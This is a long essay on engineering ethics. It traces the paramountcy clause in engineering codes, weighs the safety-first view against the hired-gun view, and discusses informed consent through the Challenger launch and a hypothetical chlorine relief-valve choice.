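# Safety first in engineering ethics and the public's consent to added risk

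## What does it mean that engineers must hold public safety paramount?

Engineering ethics is the study of what engineers owe to their clients, employers, colleagues and the public. Its best-known rule is the paramountcy clause, which appears in most engineering codes and requires engineers to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount, above their other professional duties. People who take the clause literally hold the safety-first view, that protecting the public from harm is an engineer's first professional duty. Their main opponents hold the hired-gun view, that an engineer owes the client competent, lawful work and owes the public nothing more than any citizen does.

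People disagree about what the duty to hold public safety paramount requires of an engineer whose project is lawful, well designed and still somewhat dangerous. One strict answer is the ambient-risk rule. Ambient risk is the level of risk that people in a place already live with. Under the rule, engineers should not take part in projects that raise it unless information about the increase is generally available.

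### The clause in present codes

The first of the six canons in the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) code is that engineers shall "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." NSPE is an American body for licensed engineers of all branches. In the latest revision listed in its history of the code, from July 2019, it added a rule on dignity and discrimination and did not change the first canon.

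The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) used almost the same words until 2020. The first canon of ASCE's *Code of Ethics* (2017) joined "hold paramount" to a duty to strive for sustainable development. The society's board replaced that text on 26 October 2020, and ASCE's *Code of Ethics* now commits members to "first and foremost, protect the health, safety, and welfare of the public." The new code drops the word "paramount" but ranks engineers' duties more clearly. It lists five groups to whom engineers have duties, in order of priority: society, the natural and built environment, the profession, clients and employers, and peers. It also states that the duty to protect the public overrides all the others. Brock Barry, who chaired the drafting committee, told ASCE (2020) that codes in the older format could leave an engineer unable to work out which canon took precedence in a conflict.

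British civil engineers work under a softer rule. The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) last amended its code on 24 March 2026, and ICE (2026) requires members to have "full regard for the public interest", particularly on health and safety. A member can give full regard to several things at once, and the next rule in the code requires the same regard for the environment. ICE (2026) described this as putting the environment on a par with health and safety. The guidance attached to the code is still demanding. Members must take all reasonable steps to protect people, even where that means doing more than law and industry practice require, and they should not increase anyone's health, safety or welfare risks to be commercially competitive. This last provision comes close to the ambient-risk rule, but it covers only one motive for adding risk and does not mention disclosure.

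Canada still uses the stronger word, "paramount." Engineers Canada, the national body for the profession's regulators, calls on engineers to hold paramount both public welfare and environmental protection.

### From the client to the public

American engineers resisted written rules of conduct for decades. In 1877 Gabriel Leverich, ASCE's secretary, proposed a resolution declaring it unprofessional for an engineer to stay in a job after an employer had overruled him on a serious risk to life or property. The board voted it down. According to Hoke (2007), ASCE's general counsel, the society's leaders regarded conduct as a matter of personal honour and thought no respectable engineer needed the instruction.

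The first codes came a generation later and dealt mostly with business. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) reprints several of them. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers (AIEE) adopted its code in 1912 and told the engineer to consider "the protection of a client's or employer's interests his first professional obligation." ASCE's 1914 code is often grouped with it, but that code leaves the public out altogether rather than ranking it below the client. Its six articles cover faithful service to clients, fees, advertising and good manners between rival engineers.

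In 1977 the Engineers' Council for Professional Development (ECPD), a joint body of the engineering societies, approved a code that made the paramountcy clause the first canon and moved the duty to act as a "faithful agent" of the client down to the fourth. The older AIEE code had required engineers to try to remedy dangerous defects and to bring them to the attention of the client or employer, but to do nothing further. Under the ECPD's guidelines, engineers whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers the public must warn the client or employer and also notify other proper authority as appropriate. The AIEE had also wanted technical criticism kept out of the public press, whereas the ECPD asked engineers to do what they could to supply published standards and test codes that would "enable the public to understand the degrees of safety" of their products. Engineers who follow that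 guideline give people some of what they need to consent to a risk or refuse it.

The change was gradual. In 1924 the American Association of Engineers, which hoped to enrol engineers of every kind, already told members to regard "duty to the public welfare as paramount to all other obligations", but Luegenbiehl and Davis judge that none of these early reforms achieved much. The ECPD's canons of 1946 were more successful, and all eight major engineering societies had adopted or assented to them by the end of 1947. The canons call for "due regard" for the life and health of the public and of employees, but do not rank the public against the client (reprinted in Ludwigson, *Canons of Ethics for Engineers*, 2025).

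The ECPD put the public first in 1974, according to the encyclopedia article *Engineering Ethics*. ASCE followed on 25 September 1976, the date Hoke (2011) gives for its board's vote, although ASCE's own announcement in 2020 dated the previous full rewrite to 1974. Hoke describes the pressures behind ASCE's decision. The Department of Justice had told the society that its ban on price competition broke antitrust law, which forced a review of the whole code. Vice President Spiro Agnew had resigned during a grand jury investigation into kickbacks on an engineering contract, and members wanted a stronger statement of what the profession stood for. The reviewers noticed that the existing code did not mention the public welfare, which they took to be the engineer's primary concern. The board adopted the new clause even though ASCE's own disciplinary committee objected that the language was ambiguous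 and hard to enforce, and that some of its past cases could not have gone ahead under it.

### Risk and safety

Engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its magnitude. A dam with a one-in-100,000 chance each year of failing and killing 1,000 people has a risk of 0.01 deaths a year. A machine with a one-in-100 chance each year of killing its single operator has the same risk by this measure, though many people would see the two differently.

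Every structure and machine carries some risk, so a thing is usually defined as safe when its risks are acceptable. Engineers can estimate the probability and severity of harm from tests, records and calculation. Whether a risk is acceptable, however, is a judgement about whether it is worth taking, and two people who agree on every estimate can still disagree about that.

### Who belongs to the public

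The codes do not define "the public", and Luegenbiehl and Davis work out a definition using the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, unanimously recommended against launching in near-freezing weather because the O-rings that sealed the boosters' segments might fail. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed, but approved the launch after his boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. An O-ring failed and the seven astronauts died. The astronauts worked for Thiokol's client, so it is not obvious that a duty to the public covered them.

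Luegenbiehl and Davis interpret "the public" as people whose lack of information, technical knowledge or time to deliberate leaves them vulnerable to what an engineer does for a client. They reach this definition by asking what rational engineers could have meant by the term, given that they and their families live with the results. If it meant everyone more or less equally, the duty would not cover a hazard that struck only children or only people with bad lungs. But if it meant anyone at all, engineers could never build an aeroplane, a mountain tunnel or a chemical plant, since each puts somebody at some risk.

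On this definition, a person can belong to the public with respect to one danger and not another. The Challenger astronauts knew about the ice forming on the boosters and could have called off the launch over it, so they were informed participants in that risk. But they were members of the public with respect to the O-rings, because nobody had told them about that danger. Lund could have met his duty by refusing to approve the launch, or by insisting that someone brief the astronauts and let them decide.

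The argument also applies to workers. A worker who does not know about a hazard cannot bargain over it, so being paid to take the risks of the job is not a reason to exclude them. It applies to users of a product too, because a buyer who cannot detect a defect is as exposed as a passer-by.

However, Luegenbiehl and Davis's definition leaves out the power to stop a dangerous activity. A woman who lives beside a refinery and has read every safety report on it has both the information and the time she needs, but she cannot shut the refinery down. She is a bystander, a person exposed to a risk who neither bought the product nor agreed to the work, and it would be odd if she lost the engineer's protection by reading the reports. Their own example relies on this power, since the astronauts were outside the public with respect to the ice because they knew about it and could stop the launch.

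Engineering codes differ in how they treat workers. The 1946 canons named employees next to the public. ICE now covers "everyone engaged in the project" in the same sentence as the public, and Engineers Canada puts workplace safety in the same clause as public safety. ASCE places workplace safety among duties to peers, the last of its five groups of duties.

### Informed consent

The idea that a person may accept a risk by agreeing to it is most developed in medicine. A patient's agreement to an operation counts as informed consent when the doctor has disclosed the risks and alternatives, and the patient understands them, is competent to decide, decides without threats or undue pressure, and could have refused.

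Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A surgeon may disclose a risk in statistics that the patient cannot follow. A sedated patient may sign a form that she would have understood an hour earlier. A prisoner offered parole for joining a drug trial may be competent and fully informed and still not be choosing freely. Lund had an easy case by this standard, because the people at risk were seven highly trained adults who could have declined to fly. An engineer planning a reservoir above a town must consider thousands of people, some of them children, and no single resident can stop the project by refusing.

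### What force a code has

A doctor or lawyer who breaks the profession's rules may lose the right to practise. Most American engineers face no comparable threat. Every state has a law governing engineering practice, as ASCE's *Guidance on Licensing and Ethical Responsibilities for Civil Engineers* (2023) explains, and licenses professional engineers under it. But according to *Engineering Ethics*, most American engineers have no licence, most belong to no professional society, and most work for large business organisations. An engineer without a licence cannot resist a manager by saying she would lose her licence if she complied.

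Engineering societies rarely punish members for breaking their codes. Luegenbiehl and Davis wrote in 1992 that such members were unlikely to be expelled or even formally censured, and they compared codes to moral rules that guide conscience and public judgement. NSPE's code has somewhat more weight because the state societies have a role in regulating licensed engineers. Since 1954, NSPE has also had a Board of Ethical Review, which applies the code to hypothetical cases (NSPE, 2026). ASCE states in a note to its code that the code does not establish a standard of care, which courts use in negligence suits.

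Elsewhere the clause can have the force of regulation. In Saskatchewan, the *Code of Ethics* of APEGS, the province's engineering and geoscience regulator, places "hold paramount" in bylaws that cover every member and licensee. Canada's national guideline binds nobody directly, according to Engineers Canada's *Ethics and Engineering*. ICE reserves the right to discipline members whose conduct causes concern under its code.

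### How much safety, and who decides

An engineer who accepts the clause as binding still has to know how much safety is enough. One answer is to follow the technical standards, and NSPE tells engineers to approve only documents that conform to them. That works for a conventional bridge, but it would not have helped Lund, because Thiokol was using O-rings in a way so new that no manual of safety specifications covered it. ICE's guidance that reasonable steps may go beyond law and best practice implies that standards can fall short even where they exist, but it gives no figure or test for how much further to go.

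*Engineering Ethics* reports that scientists and engineers tend to call a risk acceptable when the likely benefits outweigh the likely harms, and may want to keep the decision for themselves because they think the public is ill-informed. Representatives of the public tend to ask whether people consented to the risk and whether the risks and benefits are fairly distributed.

The NSPE, ASCE and ICE codes all leave open whether the engineer, the client, a regulator or the people exposed should decide that a particular risk is acceptable. American engineers once tried to settle part of this question privately. NSPE banned its members from bidding competitively and defended the ban in court by arguing that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. The ruling, which concerned fees, held that a professional association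 may not restrain competition because it believes competition is against the public interest, and that concerns about quality belonged in lawful standards and regulation.

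## What is the hired-gun view, and what else might an engineer owe the public?

By the early 1980s the main American engineering societies had put the public first in their codes, but many engineers did not accept the ranking. Taft Broome, a civil engineer at Howard University, heard their objections while he chaired the ethics committee of the American Association of Engineering Societies (AAES), which wanted one code for the whole profession. In his 1986 Washington Post essay, "The Slippery Ethics of Engineering", he set out the competing positions and reported that some engineers openly denied that public safety was their main responsibility.

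### Broome's four codes

Broome's essay describes four moral codes for engineers. The public-safety code ranks public safety above everything else, and Broome took its wording from the Roman orator Cicero: "the safety of the public shall be the highest law." Engineers who follow the balancing code weigh the interests of the public, the client and their own company, and trust common sense to get the weights right. The contractarian code limits engineers' duties to the people with whom they have contracts, which excludes the public. Under the informed-consent code, engineers must tell people about the risks of a project, because each project is partly an experiment on the public.

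Broome meant the essay to describe engineering, and he told the class that he was not saying what it should be. He thought public safety was not the highest law in engineering, whatever engineers believed in 1986. "Slippery" referred to the slippery slope, where an engineer who gives up safety as the fixed standard may find no obvious place to stop.

The four codes came from arguments in the AAES committee. The members told Broome they had never taken a formal class in ethics, yet some argued from principle and others from consequences, much as philosophy students do when reading Kant and Mill. The hardest fight was over the word "paramount". Broome told the class that the committee spent about five years on the code and could not submit one until it had settled that dispute. Members who opposed the word said it would hurt business. They also wanted every engineer to feel loyal to their employer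 and feared that the profession would break down without that loyalty. A few doubted that serving the public was the engineer's job.

Broome linked the split to rank. NSPE, an early supporter of putting the public first, drew almost all its members from line engineers, who do the technical work, while managers tended to lead the professional societies. But it was a manager, Bill Middleton, who ended the dispute. He had long argued for balancing, then on the train home to Philadelphia he wrote a set of canons that put the public first. Broome inserted them in the code and sent it to the association's president without a written vote, and nobody objected. Broome never learned why Middleton changed his mind, so the episode is weak evidence that the public-safety side had the better argument.

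One of Broome's arguments did trouble the committee. Whenever a member said that engineers should balance competing interests, Broome asked what rule sets the balance. One member answered that you know a balance when you see it. Broome recognised this as a real position in ethics, which holds that people of good character simply see what is right. But he thought any actual rule would have to put something first, which would bring back paramountcy.

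That last step does not follow. An engineer could follow a definite rule under which neither safety nor money always comes first, such as spending on safety until the next $10 million would save less than one life. But the committee's balancers offered no rule. If an engineer can say only that the balance looked right, the people living near the project have nothing to check, and her salary comes from one of the interests she claims to weigh.

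The class also looked at a softer wording from IEEE, the international society for electrical engineers. Under its code in 2006, members were to accept responsibility for making decisions "consistent with" public safety. Broome thought this assumed that an engineer could always satisfy both the public and the client. He disagreed, and would have moved the sentence to the preamble as an ideal. IEEE has since added "hold paramount" to its first rule.

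Broome also claimed that the other three codes, unlike the balancing code, rest on the premise that public safety comes first. The contractarian code leaves the public out, but the claim makes sense if contractarians believe that people are safest when each engineer works loyally for a client and the law protects everyone else. The best case for the hired-gun view builds on this belief.

### The case for the hired-gun view

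Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who has written on engineers and military research, describes a "guns for hire" view on which engineers should make their skills available to anyone willing to pay, presumably within the law. This is close to Broome's contractarian code, except that a strict contractarian owes strangers nothing, while an engineer who holds the hired-gun view owes them what any citizen does, including not injuring them through carelessness.

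Johnson thought that Samuel Florman came "very close" to the hired-gun view in "Moral Blueprints", his October 1978 essay in Harper's. Florman was a civil engineer who helped run a construction company and became the profession's best-known essayist.

The main argument for the hired-gun view is that the public's representatives, rather than engineers, should decide how much risk is acceptable. How much danger a town should accept from a dam in return for cheaper electricity is a question about values, and an engineering degree gives nobody special authority over it. Democracies settle such questions through legislatures, agencies and courts. Voters can remove legislators, but they don't elect engineers. An engineer who turns down lawful work because she thinks it too dangerous is acting on her own opinion of what risk is acceptable. If most of her colleagues share that opinion, a few thousand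 experts can block something the public's representatives chose to allow. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in its 1978 ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding.

Florman added that engineers have little power to set society's goals anyway. They "do not make the laws", he writes in *Sampler*, a selection of passages from his books, and they have neither the money nor a voice in the media. He also doubted that the public wants what the paramountcy clause promises. Redundant safety features are not hard to design, he wrote in *The Civilized Engineer*, but they are expensive. Engineers would have an easier time if their fellow citizens said clearly that safety should come first "whatever the cost", he thought, but "the people do not say this."

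Broome told his class that he had seen engineers and the public disagree about a margin of safety. The engineers would go back to a public meeting and say that they could make the water safer, but a glass of it would cost a dollar. People then began to agree with the engineers.

Loyalty also has practical value. A client who expects his engineer to act on her private scruples has a reason to tell her less, and an engineer who knows less about a project is less able to find its dangers. The same reasoning supports a lawyer's duty to a client the lawyer may dislike. People with unpopular but lawful aims still need competent help, and if engineers refused work on grounds of conscience, some of these people would be left with incompetent designers.

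Florman also compares engineers to surgeons. As Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains the analogy, a surgeon who is tempted to botch an operation for personal reasons, and who is the only person able to perform it, must put those reasons aside and operate. Likewise, an engineer must put aside her own moral objections when society asks her to do a task that is "socially sanctioned and politically validated".

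The surgeon analogy does not fully support the hired-gun view. A surgeon who puts her feelings aside does so for the patient, who bears the risk of the operation and stands to gain from it, whereas an engineer's client may bear none of the risk. "Politically validated" is also a stricter condition than "lawful". A motorway that a legislature has debated and funded meets it, but a manufacturer's private decision to use thinner steel, which no legislator has ever considered, does not obviously do so. To cover that case, a defender of the view must say that the public has approved whatever its laws do not forbid.

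Florman may not have wanted to go so far. In *The Existential Pleasures of Engineering* he wrote that he wanted young engineers to serve the public interest "as they see it". He complained that engineers had once put an unthinking faith in efficiency and progress, and were now in danger of doing the same with "social responsibility". "Beware of slogans", he warned. An engineer who serves the public interest as she sees it will sometimes refuse a lawful job, so the view in this book is not a pure hired-gun view.

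### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that engineers know things nobody else does. Vivian Weil, who worked on professional ethics at the Illinois Institute of Technology, told the Los Angeles Times after the Challenger accident that engineers are in the best position to appreciate the dangers of a product (*Reassessment of Role*). If so, the client and the regulator may approve a risk only because they do not understand it.

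A defender of the hired-gun view can reply that knowing the size of a danger is different from knowing whether it is worth running. This is correct, but it only answers the claim that engineers should have a veto and does not explain why they may keep quiet. Legislators cannot regulate a hazard they have never heard of, so the democratic argument works only if somebody tells them about it. Florman himself later gave a reason to worry about legislators' knowledge when, writing in 2007 for Tau Beta Pi, an engineering honour society, he counted one engineer among the 540 members of Congress.

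Several writers have treated telling people about danger as a duty in its own right. McGinn (2023), in *Reflections on Ethics*, lists four basic responsibilities of engineers and scientists: not to cause harm through their work, to prevent harm from it, to alert the people whom it puts at risk, and to serve their employer or client. A hired gun accepts the duty to serve and, as an ordinary citizen, most of the duty not to cause harm, but rejects the duty to alert people when the law does not require it. Broome, in *Engineering Responsibility for Hazardous Technologies* (1987), wanted engineers also to tell the public how far their judgements rest on something other than science. He thought people deciding whether to accept a hazard need to know how much of the engineer's confidence comes from rules of thumb.

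Another objection is that market bargaining does not protect outsiders from harm. Broome's example of the glass of water is an easy case, because the people who pay for the water also drink it. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant is not a party to the bargain, and she may get none of the money that the plant saves by being less safe.

English and American law once took the contractarian side. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an injured coachman could not recover damages from the supplier of a defective wheel, and the case became the usual authority for the rule that only the parties to a contract could sue. Courts later abandoned that rule for personal injury and property damage but kept it for purely financial losses, according to Whitten Law Office's *Recovery of Economic Loss from a Design Professional by a Contractor* (2015). Engineers still try to keep the older rule by contract.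 Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Shackled by liability to third parties* quotes a standard American agreement from 2002 which provides that nothing in it creates any duty to contractors, suppliers and others outside the agreement. Such a clause can limit what the contract gives outsiders, but it cannot by itself remove a duty that the law imposes independently, so an engineer's promise to obey the law may include duties to people outside the contract.

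On the hired-gun view, an engineer owes the public nothing more than any citizen does, so how much she owes depends on what every citizen owes. University courses often teach that engineers owe more. Cleveland State University's *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, for instance, teaches that engineers have special responsibilities beyond what law or common morality requires. The philosopher Kenneth Alpern, whose 1983 argument Kanemitsu (2009) summarises in *技術者倫理と公衆に対する責任*, accepts the hired gun's starting point. He argues that everyone should take due care not to contribute to serious harm, and more care the greater the possible harm and the more central their part in causing it. A petrol tanker driver therefore owes more care than a car driver, although both follow the same moral rule, and an engineer who designs the tanker's brakes is in a similar position. If Alpern is right, engineers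 owe the public a good deal even under the same moral rules as everyone else.

The complicity objection holds that an engineer who knows a design will probably kill someone and draws it anyway has helped to bring about the death, even if the client gave the order and another engineer would have done the work. Florman replied that safety should depend on laws and institutions rather than on engineers' consciences. In *The Introspective Engineer* he accepted that society will always need honourable and courageous technologists, but argued that a system which relies on heroism is "neither stable nor efficient" and that a wise society does not expect martyrdom from its citizens.

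The reply is a strong objection to expecting engineers to save the public by resigning. Engineers do suffer for speaking up, and by 1986 IEEE had investigated cases of harassment and supported lawsuits by engineers whose employers had fired them. But even if society should not depend on engineers' refusals, refusing may still be right and taking part may still do harm. Engineers can also protect people in ways that require less personal sacrifice. Robert Baum, another philosopher whom Kanemitsu discusses, proposed in 1994 to replace the paramountcy clause with two responsibilities. Engineers would have to recognise that everyone whom a project may affect has a right to an appropriate part in the decisions about it. They would also have to do everything possible to give those people complete, accurate and understandable information. Baum wanted the engineering societies to set up the channels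 for this, so that individual engineers would not have to be heroes to follow their code. He admitted that he had no detailed answer for large technologies, where nobody can say in advance who is at risk.

### A cheaper valve

Broome's class discussed a relief valve that failed in March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. This one opened as it should but did not close again. The operators' instruments did not show that it was still open, and the reactor overheated as cooling water escaped.

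Suppose a chemical company is installing a tank of chlorine near a row of houses and must choose between two relief valves. Pressure in the tank will rise high enough to need the valve about once in ten years. The better valve sticks shut once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The cheaper one sticks once in 100, saves the company $50,000, and meets every law and technical standard. If the valve sticks, the tank will burst and kill five residents on average. Over twenty years, the chance of a burst is about 0.2 per cent with the better valve and 2 per cent with the cheaper one, so the cheaper valve adds 0.09 expected deaths.

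The company asks for the cheaper valve. An engineer following any of the four codes would first tell the company about the failure rates, because even a contractarian owes her client honest advice. Many real disputes probably end there, with the client buying the better valve. The codes' verdicts differ if the company understands the figures and still wants to save the money.

An engineer who follows the public-safety code will not approve the cheaper valve, because she must put the residents' lives ahead of the company's $50,000. If the company overrules her, she will warn the proper authority. But she does accept the remaining 0.2 per cent risk, so she still needs to explain why it is tolerable when the higher one is not.

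A balancer's answer depends on her rule for balancing. If she values each life saved at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected lives saved by the better valve are worth $900,000, and she will insist on that valve. By the same rule, she would accept the cheaper valve if it saved the company $1 million. A colleague who balances by feel might notice only the 98 per cent chance that nothing will happen, and side with the client.

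The contractarian fits the cheaper valve because the residents are not her clients, and she considers them only as people who might sue. An engineer who holds the hired-gun view will probably fit it too, but she has to ask whether doing so would be careless by the standard that applies to everyone. If she accepts Alpern's account of that standard, it is hard to see how she could meet it with a tenfold increase in the chance of killing residents, made to save the price of a good car.

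Under the informed-consent code, neither valve is right or wrong in itself. The engineer may install the cheaper one if the residents know the failure rates and agree. Since the company keeps the $50,000, the residents have little reason to agree unless it offers them something in return, such as a lower electricity bill or a share of the saving. If the company tells her to keep the figures confidential, she must stop work on the valve, whereas a contractarian engineer would keep working and say nothing.

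Most of the disagreement disappears if the tank is on an empty site. If the company's owner is the only person who ever goes near it, and he has read the figures and chosen the cheaper valve himself, the contractarian and the engineer who works by informed consent will both install that valve, and the balancer probably will too. An engineer who follows the public-safety code has to decide whether a man who knowingly risks only his own life still belongs to the public. He does not on Luegenbiehl and Davis's definition.

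## Why should safety come first for engineers?

An engineer who refuses to fit a cheaper but less safe valve can point to the paramountcy clause, the rule in engineering codes that puts public safety first. But her client may reasonably ask why engineers should have such a rule. Some philosophers answer that engineers do better when they hold one another to it. Others appeal to a bargain between the profession and the public, to engineers' special knowledge, or to the purpose of engineering.

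An argument of this kind may show only that engineers have a strong duty to protect the public, one that usually outweighs a client's wishes but might not if enough money were at stake. That would not establish the safety-first view, which puts the duty ahead of the client's wishes however much the client stands to gain.

### An agreement among engineers

The philosopher Michael Davis gave the best-known defence of the safety-first clause in a 1991 essay that the Online Ethics Center later republished. Davis (2009) argued in *Thinking Like an Engineer* that engineers need a code of ethics to decide how to act and to judge one another, and he applied the argument to Robert Lund's decision the night before the Challenger launch.

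Lund had good reason to worry about the O-rings. They had tended to erode on earlier flights, and the worst erosion had come on the coldest launch. Thiokol had done almost no testing below 40°F (4°C), so its engineers had to extrapolate. NASA would not launch without Thiokol's approval, and its staff were "surprised" and "appalled" by the evidence behind the recommendation to wait. Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, looked at that evidence again and decided the rings should hold. Another vice-president, Joseph Kilminster, was ready to sign the approval if Lund agreed. Lund repeated his objections. Mason then told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", as Cleveland State University reprints the quote, and Lund gave way.

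Mason cannot have meant that Lund should forget what he knew about rockets, because Mason was also an engineer and had just used his training to assess the evidence. Luegenbiehl and Davis conclude that the manager's hat and the engineer's hat differ in what the person wearing them may weigh against safety. A manager could weigh the danger to the astronauts against a contract that had earned Thiokol $150 million in profit. Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that engineers have agreed among themselves not to do that.

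One argument is that a code of ethics is an agreement among people who want to serve the same ideal, in this case making safe and useful things, and who can serve it better together than alone. Nobody has to sign it. Lund may never have joined an engineering society or promised to follow the code, but he had benefited from calling himself an engineer, so, on this argument, it is fair to hold him to the rules that come with the name.

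To show why engineers would want the agreement, Luegenbiehl and Davis imagine the profession without it. Most days would be much the same, but occasionally an employer would ask an engineer for something profitable that put other people at risk, and she could object only as a private person. The employer could treat her scruples as a defect, like a tendency to make mistakes, and replace her with someone who had no such scruples, so the dangerous work would go ahead anyway.

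An engineer's refusal to do a dangerous job is more likely to protect people if other engineers would refuse it too. Suppose a client will ask five engineers in turn, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing. All five refuse only 3 per cent of the time, so the job almost always gets done. If each has a 95 per cent chance of refusing, all five refuse 77 per cent of the time, so an engineer who refuses has a good chance of protecting somebody.

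So each engineer has a reason to want the others to put the public first, but Lund also needs a reason to do it himself when he may lose his job. Luegenbiehl and Davis suggest that, to justify an exception, he could mention his job, Mason's job and the future of Thiokol, since NASA might look for a more agreeable supplier. But almost every engineer under pressure could say something similar. If engineers accepted such excuses from one another, the agreement would protect nobody, including Lund. He also let down the engineers who had recommended against the launch and had a right to expect his support.

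The argument does not fit Lund's position perfectly, because his refusal alone would have stopped the launch. Nobody could have replaced him that evening, and Kilminster would not sign without him. The agreement matters mainly because it helps explain why he had that power. NASA let the technical people block a launch, which makes sense only if engineers refuse for safety reasons and will not change their answer because a manager asks.

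Luegenbiehl and Davis also assume that engineers generally keep the agreement. If they did not, the code would have no force in practice and Lund would have to rely on his own judgement. As evidence, they point out that Thiokol's engineers did what the code asks. The philosopher Edmund Byrne (2000) mentions more evidence in his review of Davis's 1998 book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, which has the same title as the essay. He reports that Davis and his colleagues studied ten firms in and around Chicago and found that engineers there were not conscious of codes but did stress safety and quality. This suggests some shared practice, although people can stress safety and still trade it for money.

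The thought experiment works best for an engineer who minds putting strangers at risk. One who does not mind has no conflict between conscience and career, and might prefer a profession that promised its clients complete loyalty. Davis can reply that this engineer also drives over bridges and has children who live near chemical plants, so he has a reason to want other engineers to be careful. But a shopkeeper has the same reason. To bind the engineer in particular, the argument depends on a moral premise as well as self-interest, namely that it is unfair to enjoy other people's restraint without showing any.

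Engineers can also make agreements that are bad for everyone else. Early codes forbade engineers to take work from a colleague who already had it, which protected engineers and did little for clients. Luegenbiehl and Davis accept that the rules of a profession, like the rules of a game, can be immoral, and they defend the paramountcy clause by what it requires.

Davis's argument supports more than a strong duty, because a rule that merely gave safety great weight would be easy to evade. Mason was in effect inviting Lund to weigh safety against other concerns. Under such a rule, an engineer who approved the launch could say that he had given safety great weight and found it narrowly outweighed, and his colleagues could not show that he had broken the rule. They could if the rule said that a client's profit is never a reason to endanger people who do not know the risk. But engineers could also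 agree on a fixed limit, such as a maximum yearly chance of death for anyone living near a plant, and let clients save money as long as the risk stayed below it. That rule would be just as easy to check. Davis's argument therefore supports some level of protection that no client can reduce to save money, and putting safety first is one way to provide it.

### A bargain with the public

Many textbooks describe engineers' duty to put safety first as their side of a bargain with society. Cleveland State University's version starts from the fact that people without training in structural engineering cannot tell whether a bridge is safe to cross, so they have to trust those who designed and inspected it. The public lets professions write their own standards and decide whom to admit, and in return expects their members to use their expertise for the public good and hold one another to account.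 *Trained to Disengage*, a study of engineering students, puts more emphasis on power. Professions have a virtual monopoly over entire areas of social life, and engineers have so much influence over complex technical systems that they have a duty to work for the public good.

Luegenbiehl and Davis doubt that such a bargain explains engineering codes. They argue that if engineers accepted a code only in return for high pay and prestige, they would have little reason to care so much about its details, since society seems content with any of several versions. They add that the bargain would not explain why the early codes spent so much space on how engineers should treat one another. These are good objections to the bargain as a history of the codes, but weaker objections to it as an account of the paramountcy clause, which is the part of a code that the public would most obviously ask for.

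The more serious difficulty is that many engineers may never have received their side of the bargain. Deborah Johnson raised this kind of doubt in a 1992 paper comparing American engineering with other professions. She examined two standard accounts of where professionals' social responsibilities come from and found neither satisfactory for engineers. She concluded that American engineers had social responsibilities as persons but did not then have them as engineers. The responsibilities the existing system gave them were "ambiguous and weak." She thought a case could be made for stronger ones, but it would have to begin with what engineering is for.

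Her conclusion is plausible for American engineers. Most have no licence and work for large companies, so the public has given them neither a monopoly nor much independence. Lund was a vice-president and still changed his answer when his boss pressed him. An engineer might fairly say that she will accept a doctor's duties when she is as free to refuse as a doctor is. This reply works less well for a licensed engineer whose signature the law requires on drawings, or for an engineer in Saskatchewan, where the clause is part of the regulator's bylaws.

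Even a complete bargain between engineers and the public would commit engineers only to its terms, and the public might not ask them to put safety first. Florman doubted that people want safety at any price, and courts usually ask professionals for reasonable care. Engineering societies do promise in their codes to hold safety paramount, and people who rely on that promise can expect engineers to keep it. But ASCE also says that its code does not establish a standard of care, so the promise is weaker than the word "paramount" suggests. A bargain can justify a strong duty for engineers who have received something in return, but it justifies putting safety first only where the profession has clearly offered to do so.

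### What engineers know

Johnson's remark that engineers have responsibilities as persons suggests a simpler argument. Anyone who knows about a serious danger and can do something about it has a reason to act, and engineers are often the only people who know. Cech and Finelli (2021) argue in *Training Watchdog Engineers* that as technologies grow more complex, laypeople are less able to understand or opt out of them, so the public increasingly depends on engineers to step in when companies or governments endanger people.

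Kenneth Alpern makes a similar argument about the petrol tanker driver, and he also holds that a careful person should be ready to make some sacrifices. His rule doesn't mention any profession, which raises the question of whether the engineer's duty is a professional duty at all.

In one sense, the duty to put safety first is not special to engineers. A crane operator who notices a crack in the boom should report it, and so should the engineer who inspects the crane or a retired engineer who sees it. Byrne thinks Davis misses this because Davis's approach treats the demands of a professional organisation as if they were all the ethical demands on its members. Byrne is right that some duties exist without a code. If no engineering society had ever written one, it would still have been wrong to launch Challenger's crew without telling them about the O-rings.

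A duty can, however, begin in ordinary morality and become professional later. *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, a 2004 workshop paper, reports that before 1992 physicists seem to have thought of physics as a discipline rather than a profession, and that people have increasingly realised since then that research affects the welfare of many others. Research already had this effect before physics was called a profession.

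The name still has practical value, because an employer can dismiss an engineer's private objection more easily than one that any competent colleague would share. Luegenbiehl and Davis also think the professional rule is stricter than ordinary morality, which lets people give extra weight to those close to them. A father may drive his child to school, for example, although another car on the road slightly raises the risk of a fatal accident. In their view, engineers may not give the same extra weight to their own jobs or their employers' interests when the safety of the public is at stake.

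The driving example is weaker than it looks. In *The Social Nature of Engineering and Its Implications for Risk Taking*, Ross and Athanassoulis compare driving with Judith Jarvis Thomson's case of a man who plays Russian roulette with an unknowing victim. Almost all road users benefit from driving and share its risks, they say, and society broadly agrees that it is necessary. The roulette player's victim gains nothing and does not know about the gamble. The astronauts in Lund's case did have something to gain from the flight, but they too were unaware of the danger that killed them. Ordinary morality may therefore have forbidden Lund's decision even without a code of ethics.

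Ordinary morality does not necessarily put safety first. Even a well-run chemical plant exposes nearby residents to a risk they did not choose, but neighbours who work there may think the risk is worth taking. Alpern's rule requires the engineer to take more care as the danger grows, but the plant's benefits always count. Her special knowledge gives her a strong duty of care, which will nearly always outweigh those benefits when a hazard is likely and deadly.

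### What engineering is for

Johnson wanted the case for stronger duties to begin with the purpose of engineering, and Allison Ross and Nafsika Athanassoulis try to make that case. They compare engineering to medicine. A torturer who uses a doctor's knowledge of anatomy is not practising medicine, because medicine is for the good of patients. Likewise, they argue, using engineering knowledge counts as engineering only when it serves engineering's purpose, which is to apply science in new ways for the good of human beings.

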